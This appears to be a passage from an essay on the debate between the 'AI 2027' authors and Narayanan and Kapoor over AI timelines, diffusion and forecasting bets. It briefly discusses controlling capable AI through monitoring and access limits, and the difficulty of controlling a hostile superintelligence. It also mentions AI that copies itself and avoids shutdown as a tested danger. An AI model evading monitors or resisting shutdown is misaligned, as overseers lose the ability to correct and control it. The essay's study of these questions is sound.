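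This answer is consistent, but it makes their view harder to test. They acknowledge that in chess, a person with an AI can hardly do better than copy its moves, and so draws with the AI without contributing anything. If the same became true of forecasting, a draw would no longer be evidence that human ability had kept up.

### Is it a fault to give no dates?

The "AI 2027" team often asks Narayanan and Kapoor what the world will look like in 2027, and they answer that it will look much as it did in 2025. The team then asks about 2035 or 2045, and regards the lack of a detailed scenario as a weakness. Alexander couldn't get a date for transformative AI from Narayanan and Kapoor, so he guessed from a historical analogy in their essay that they meant 50 to 100 years. He asked because he thinks people should start preparing even if a crisis is 50 years away, just as many now wish that earlier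 generations had acted on climate change.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that detailed scenarios are a useful exercise only within the other worldview. In their own, the future depends heavily on what people and institutions choose to do. As evidence, they cite Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 looks like". It was strikingly accurate about the technology, but its predictions about the effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he has conceded. Even someone who expects rapid change may decline to describe the result. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, expects AI to take over AI research from end to end, and thinks this would lead to a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future".

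So it isn't a fault to leave out the scenario, but dates also make a forecast easier to test. Because "AI 2027" gave dates, people could show within a year that parts of its timeline were too fast. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that the effects of AI will take decades is also a forecast about society, but a reader can't easily tell what would refute it before 2040. They could fix this without writing a scenario by saying, for example, whether it would count against them if, by 2030, a quarter of American hospitals let AI prescribe drugs without a doctor's approval.

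### Are Narayanan and Kapoor sceptics?

Alexander says the public sees Narayanan and Kapoor as "the 'AI will be slow' people". That makes it easy to call them AI sceptics, a label they reject. They compare AI to electricity, but they also say their expectations about jobs are at the more aggressive end of the range among economists who study the subject. In *Adapting to the Transformation of Knowledge Work*, the abstract of a May 2026 talk, Narayanan called the possibility that AI might automate most cognitive labour "worth taking seriously". Two months later, in an interview quoted in *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026), he predicted that AI will do any task people can specify precisely. He expects people to keep the work that nobody can specify in advance, such as deciding what to do next.

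Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is different from Ruth's. If a company solved continual learning tomorrow, Ruth would lose her main reason for doubting that AGI is near, but Narayanan and Kapoor could still say that hospitals and courts would need decades to change how they work.

Readers who took the disappointment over GPT-5 as support for Narayanan and Kapoor missed this difference. Alexander makes a related mistake about safety. He grants that their methods of controlling AI might work in their scenario, "where AI remains minimally-intelligent and unagentic", but doubts that AI will stay so incapable. Their scenario, however, involves AI far more advanced than today's. They argue that people can stop capable AI from gaining dangerous power by auditing it, monitoring it and limiting its access. Alexander does have a reply, which is that controlling a hostile superintelligence is like defending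 yourself against a national spy agency, and ordinary security is enough only against ordinary hackers.

The title of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, adds to the confusion. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, describes an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee chief executives leaving most of their big decisions to AI. Its author couldn't see what was normal about that. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that we should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, and they admit that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

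There is some basis for the word "sceptic", though. Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent, and their prediction about forecasting elections is a claim about what AI will be unable to do. Their list of essays, *At a glance*, includes "Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't", from June 2026. A sufficiently capable AI could prove them wrong on these points, but it wouldn't refute their argument about slow diffusion.

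### Different worldviews or different numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor think the two sides miss each other's arguments because each has its own worldview, a set of assumptions, vocabulary, methods, predictions, ways of reading evidence and possibly values that reinforce one another. For example, the two sides think about intelligence differently. Alexander places it on a rough scale, with Mozart far above a tree shrew and a superintelligence far above Mozart. On such a scale, it makes sense to ask how high AI will be by 2030 and to treat rising test scores as part of the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor care about power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, which people get largely from technology. They ask who will control the technology, and test scores are of little help in answering that.

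They also say a middle position is surprisingly hard to find, because mixing the two worldviews may lead to contradictions. They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

A simpler explanation is that the two sides understand each other well enough and disagree about a few quantities. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, by the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, reduces "AI as Normal Technology" to a prediction that there is no fast path to AI so general and intelligent that it breaks the pattern of past technologies, and a choice that people will resist the temptation to stop supervising it. Narayanan and Kapoor read a draft and corrected several errors, so an outsider can apparently state their view in terms the other side would understand.

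Middle positions also seem easier to hold than the two sides suggest. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that self-improvement is real but won't produce a sudden takeoff. In the invented example above, someone could consistently think that AI will make research ten times as fast and everything else three times as fast, which would bring the total to about 12 years.

The simpler explanation works best for self-improvement, where the two sides mainly disagree about how far capable AI can shorten the later stages. It also explains part of the dispute about diffusion, although the two sides disagree about whose adoption matters as well. It doesn't work for human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor read Alexander's reply on that subject several times and still couldn't tell exactly where they and he disagreed, which they would have known if they differed only about a number. It also doesn't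 explain the argument about dated scenarios, which is about how to think about the future.

Appealing to worldviews can become a reason not to answer the other side's arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor declined to reply point by point, saying they would probably talk past Alexander in turn. They did say more about diffusion, but they didn't directly answer one of his best arguments, that the boldest users will set the pace.

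### Do separate communities keep the sides apart?

Narayanan and Kapoor describe two entrenched camps. The AI safety camp is older, and many of its opponents came together only in 2024, during the fight over a proposed AI safety law in California. Some of these opponents were companies protecting their interests, and others were scholars and advocates of progress who thought the government was exceeding its authority.

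The two camps also see different things in the workplace. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* reports that many employees of leading AI companies expect AI to automate their own jobs soon, and that Claude was writing 70 to 90 per cent of the code for Anthropic's future models. Narayanan and Kapoor hear from people who run AI strategy in other industries, and who had expected gradual change but begun to doubt themselves because of the hype. The first chain of causes will probably seem more natural to a programmer who watches AI write most of her code, and the second to a hospital manager who has spent two years getting approval for a transcription tool.

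Their audiences also want answers to different questions. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, suggests that "AI as Normal Technology" could become a catchphrase for "disaffected legal scholars and policy wonks everywhere". In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the job market of 2035, but cares more about whether AI will transform what it means to be human.

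Each side thinks the other gets more of the research. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI safety research focuses heavily on harmful capabilities, and asked for more funding for questions that matter if AI is normal technology. Alexander called this false, because papers on problems such as bias and fairness outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. The two sides may be using "AI safety research" to mean different things.

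Most of this evidence comes from journalists and the people involved, so it can't show whether the communities shaped people's beliefs or people joined communities that already agreed with them. Incentives are hard to judge for the same reason. An AI company that is raising money benefits if investors expect superintelligence soon, and one that wants to avoid regulation benefits if lawmakers think AI is ordinary, but you can't infer from either incentive what a company's employees believe.

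Separation also can't be the main reason these authors misread each other. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland had already debated Narayanan or Kapoor several times, and Alexander called the pair "maybe 75% allies". By the time Narayanan and Kapoor published their response, the two groups were working on a joint statement. Separation better explains why their readers miss the other side's arguments, since many have probably read only one of the two original essays.

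## What has made the two sides answer each other?

Narayanan and Kapoor have had more success with conversations than with written rebuttals. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they recommend moderated discussions, a format they had used eight to ten times in the previous year. If one person misreads an argument, the other can correct the misreading within a minute instead of in an essay months later. The participants also edit the conversation before publication, so they can feel free to ask stupid questions.

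Other attempts have produced something outsiders can check, such as a list of agreements, a bet with a deadline, or forecasts made before and after eight weeks of argument.

### What the two teams agreed on

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, hosted a two-day workshop. Kapoor attended, as did Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote "AI 2027", and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. They looked for disagreements about the next few years that both sides felt strongly about, and were surprised to find none.

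Carlini then drafted a joint statement. Narayanan, Kapoor, Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland rewrote it until they all thought it represented their views, and Asterisk published it in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

They began by defining "strong AGI", a term that had caused a lot of confusion. They mean something like "humans in the cloud", AI systems that learn, adapt, handle new situations, work independently and coordinate with each other at least as well as the best people. Such systems could do virtually everything people do, just as well but faster and cheaper. This standard is far higher than the ones people have used when calling Astra an AGI.

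Once the term "strong AGI" was defined, both teams could accept two claims that sound like opposite sides of the debate. The first is that until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology, which spreads gradually and mostly works as a tool. The second is that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, it will not be a normal technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor made a larger concession than it seems by accepting the second claim. They don't think anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory by scaling up LLMs, because it would need feedback from the real world, which limits how fast it can develop. If strong AGI arrives by 2035 anyway, they accept that their view has failed or is no longer useful. Scott Alexander had complained that he couldn't get them to give a date, and this comes close to one.

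The teams still disagreed about a good deal:

| Question | "AI 2027" team | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| When will strong AGI arrive? | Median dates of 2030 (Kokotajlo), 2033 (Larsen) and 2035 (Lifland) | Not soon, and any gradual route ends too far ahead to plan for |
| When will AI stop failing at everyday tasks, such as booking a flight? | Plausibly within five years, probably within ten | Probably much later |
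| Will people outperform AI at many jobs? | Not once strong AGI exists | Yes, for at least the next 50 years |
| Can people control very capable AI without solving alignment? | Other safeguards will probably fail as AI becomes superhuman | Alignment helps, but other safeguards will too |

Both teams agree that nobody has solved alignment, which means training AI to behave in line with people's values and expectations, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They also agree that current AI shouldn't control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, that independent auditors should evaluate the most advanced systems, and that governments should watch for AI companies speeding up their research in secret. A reader can support all of this without deciding which team is right about 2035.

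### How the shared expectations have held up

Both teams expected most existing benchmarks to saturate. They thought AI might match or beat human experts by 2027 or 2028 on every benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and perhaps even on ARC-AGI-3. This expectation looks right so far, and may have been too cautious. Astra saturated ARC-AGI-3 ten months after the statement came out, at least with OpenAI's adapter. Humanity's Last Exam has lasted longer, with Anthropic reporting a score of 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

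They also thought that AI might keep failing at simple chores. In a small example, the economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, that GPT-5.6 had moved his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, but that he had to supervise it for three hours.

The teams' predictions about science were less accurate. They wrote that in early 2029 people would still do most jobs, which looks plausible, and that AI would "not be able to independently discover new science". By November 2026, AI had already proved the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis.

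The teams could defend the prediction by pointing to the word "independently", since people chose the problems, and a mathematician worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis. But if a doctoral student proves a conjecture that her supervisor suggested, we still say she discovered the proof. They could also say that mathematics isn't science, but that would barely save a prediction meant to show that the world would look "basically like it does today". Both teams were too slow by more than two years on an ordinary reading, and the prediction holds on a strict reading only as a claim about who picks the questions.

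The two teams' agreement would be good evidence that they are right if they had reached it from different information, but both had read the same test results in 2025. People writing a joint statement also tend to choose claims mild enough for everyone to accept. The "AI 2027" team agreed with this one "only barely", because its own scenario had strong AGI arriving in 2027.

In an earlier forecasting tournament, superforecasters and AI experts disagreed sharply about AI's dangers. A follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had badly underestimated near-term progress, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7 per cent probability to benchmark results that AI later achieved.

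### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI that October and expected rapid progress. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give 2,000 dollars to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give 20,000 dollars to one that Marcus chooses. Both will donate the money whoever wins, so the winner decides only where the loser's donation goes.

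At those odds, Brundage needs a 91 per cent chance of winning to break even (10 ÷ 11), and Marcus needs only 9 per cent. The odds reflect Brundage's confidence and, according to the post, should not be used to infer Marcus's beliefs. But in January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning.

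The right-hand column of this table gives an example of what the judges may have to decide about each task.

| Task | A question for the judges |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | How many films must it follow? |
| Answer questions about a new novel, including what the author only implies | How many mistakes does "reliably" allow? |
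| Write brief biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality | Would an editor have to accept them unchanged? |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Do the small games of ARC-AGI-3 count? |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Whom must they persuade? |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | How can anyone show that there are no bugs? |
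| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction | Who decides, if no prize jury does? |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Who decides here? |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Does mathematics count? |
| Turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Which papers should they choose? |

Marcus and Brundage have partly settled the last question. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, they clarified that AI would succeed if it converted all 20 proofs in a sample from different areas of mathematics. The proofs may rely only on results already in libraries of computer-checked mathematics, or on results that someone could add after a limited amount of further reading.

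Marcus and Brundage argue in different ways, but their bet requires them to answer the same question. Marcus usually talks about what current systems lack, and the bet lists things he thought they lacked. Brundage had a view about the pace of progress, and the deadline makes it possible to show that view wrong. Ruth and Omar could do the same by betting on whether, by the end of 2028, an office assistant will still know a firm's filing system three months after someone explained it.

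### Who is winning?

Marcus's counts of the tasks AI has solved have varied. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he wrote that no system had solved more than four by the end of 2025, "or maybe any". On 3 September 2026, the day of Astra's launch, he wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of them. A few days later, after Huang's announcement, he said that Astra met one or two, according to *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, an anonymous news summary. Nobody has tested Astra on the whole list, so these counts are one participant's impressions.

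Brundage's best case is probably converting proofs, since Astra formalised and verified OpenAI's long and difficult Navier–Stokes solution. He can also point to ARC-AGI-3 for video games, although its games are much smaller than most commercial ones, and to the autumn's mathematical results for scientific discovery. But Marcus and Brundage wanted each task to use modest resources, and suggested about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. The computing for the Navier–Stokes solution cost at least 15 times that amount. Brundage would have to argue that the same work will be much cheaper by the end of 2027, or that another of the discoveries qualifies.

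Even if the judges accept all three, he needs five of the other seven. AI can fail at only two items on the list, so if it can write neither a Pulitzer-calibre book nor an Oscar-calibre screenplay, it must do everything else, including the bug-free program.

The judges also have to decide what AI could do, since the bet doesn't automatically count a task as a failure if nobody has tried it, perhaps because there was no money in it. Marcus and Brundage also ruled out using ten completely separate systems, but allowed some tailoring. They will choose the panel by mutual agreement, and the panel may take months to decide. This discretion makes a silly result less likely, but it also gives the loser many grounds to dispute the verdict.

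A clear verdict still wouldn't settle whether AGI exists, though a win for Brundage would be much stronger evidence than a win for Marcus. The two agree that success on eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality. They say four tasks need the abilities of an ordinary adult, two need those of an expert, and four need those of the most proficient people. A system as capable as a good lawyer and a good programmer could therefore complete six tasks, and Brundage would still lose the bet. One reader of the post thought Marcus had got "a good deal" for this reason, and Forrester complained that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI.

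A flawed bet is still better than a forecast that nobody can score. In October 2026, the investor Nathan Benaich ended the nine predictions in his annual *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027". He normally scores his predictions strictly. When he reviewed the previous year's ten, he checked every condition of each prediction and counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that Benaich gave no definition of AGI, so it's unclear how he will score this one. Lee contrasts him with the AI Futures Project, which forecasts when an "automated coder" could do an AI company's programming in place of people.

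### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk, in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described it in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* in March 2024.

The participants debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two AI experts. The 11 concerned participants were experts recommended by people in the effective altruism community and by staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. For eight weeks, both groups read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

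The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent, but not necessarily because of the sceptics. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. Alexander, Narayanan and Kapoor might likewise have disagreed about as much as before even if they had cleared up every misreading in their exchange.

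### Which cruxes explained the gap?

The participants also looked for cruxes, which were questions whose answers would be known by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of how a crux was measured. Someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 per cent and thinks that a certain event has a 20 per cent chance of happening. If it happens, they will lower their estimate to 6.2 per cent, and if it doesn't, they will raise it to 29.7 per cent. Weighted by their chances, the two possible estimates average 25 per cent (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7), so the person expects no net change. But their estimate will move either way, and the expected size of that movement shows how much the question matters.

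One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration would change their minds. The concerned participants would worry less if years passed without one. But the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The near-term economic effects of AI, and many of the capabilities people argue about, mattered even less.

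Rosenberg and colleagues point out that nobody should have expected a single question to resolve most of the disagreement. If both groups knew of an event that would soon bring their views together, they would already disagree less.

Views about the more distant future explained more of the disagreement. Both groups expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in over 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100, with the median sceptic giving this a 90 per cent chance and the median concerned participant 88 per cent. Many people would call that AGI. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinctions of large mammals that followed the arrival of humans on most continents.

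This resembles Alexander's disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor, which is also less about whether AI will become very capable than about what would follow. The 22 participants' disagreement might not represent the wider public debate, since the organisers chose them for how strongly they disagreed. The discussions also took place more than a year before the first reasoning models. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) gives a peer-reviewed account in *Risk Analysis*, but the forecasts are from 2023. Most of the questions will have answers in 2030, and until then nobody can say which group understood the near future better.

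The 2025 workshop and joint statement are the closest thing to a successor, though they involved different people and had a narrower aim. Those participants also found that they disagreed most deeply about later decades.

### Looking for an early sign

Both teams expect much the same world until early 2029, so a useful indicator has to be something that they predict differently and that shows up before the argument is over.

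The two teams ended their joint statement by saying that they were working on such metrics together. It isn't clear whether they have published any since. Narayanan and Kapoor also planned to use their leaderboard of AI agents for early warning that agents could transform a field. They consider that level of capability necessary for a large effect, but not always sufficient. If agents reached it in accountancy and accountants' work hardly changed for ten years, that would strongly support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of diffusion. If the work changed within months, they would have to explain why the usual barriers hadn't slowed it.

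Other people have suggested measuring the difference between tidy tasks and messy ones. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* names it as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. The available experiments include simulated vending machines, an "AI Village" whose agents organise live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. A shop is a good test because it raises problems that a benchmark doesn't set out in advance, such as a supplier sending the wrong milk. But one shop's results depend a great deal on its location and staff, so it would take many shops to establish a trend.

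A cheaper approach is for people to forecast when AI will be able to do their own jobs. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, from February 2026, a staff member tried AI on several work tasks and predicted when its first attempt at each would be good enough to use. One task was to rebuild an interactive website for a complicated economic model. Claude Code produced a page that ran but had too many errors and gaps to be usable. The staff member gave AI a 10 per cent chance of succeeding by the end of 2026 and a 50 per cent chance by late 2027. If a few thousand people in different occupations did this every year, Omar and Ruth would have a much better record to argue about than they have now.

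Halperin would look at real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. As a rule of thumb, he expects each extra percentage point of economic growth to add about one point to them. If AI were about to raise growth to 10 per cent a year, as some company leaders suggest, real rates should be near 10 per cent. They have risen a lot since 2021, by three or four points, and he attributes part of the rise to spending on data centres. But he also cites research by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields have on average fallen slightly around major model releases and stayed lower for weeks.

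The advantage of using interest rates as evidence is that investors lose money if they are wrong. But rates reflect only what investors expect, and investors could underestimate AI as the superforecasters did. Narayanan and Kapoor would find it hard to dismiss a jump to 8 per cent, but Kokotajlo would learn nothing new from low rates because he already knows that the market disagrees with him.

A reader of the joint statement proposed an indicator much closer to the crux of the disagreement: whether AI could learn to handle complicated travel bookings from 10 examples instead of 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI needs a long feedback loop with the real world. If AI could learn many kinds of messy work from a few examples, that loop could be very short, and they would lose one of their main reasons for expecting slow progress. If AI still needed thousands of examples for each new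 kind of work in 2028, the "AI 2027" team would have to explain how it could get past every other obstacle so quickly.
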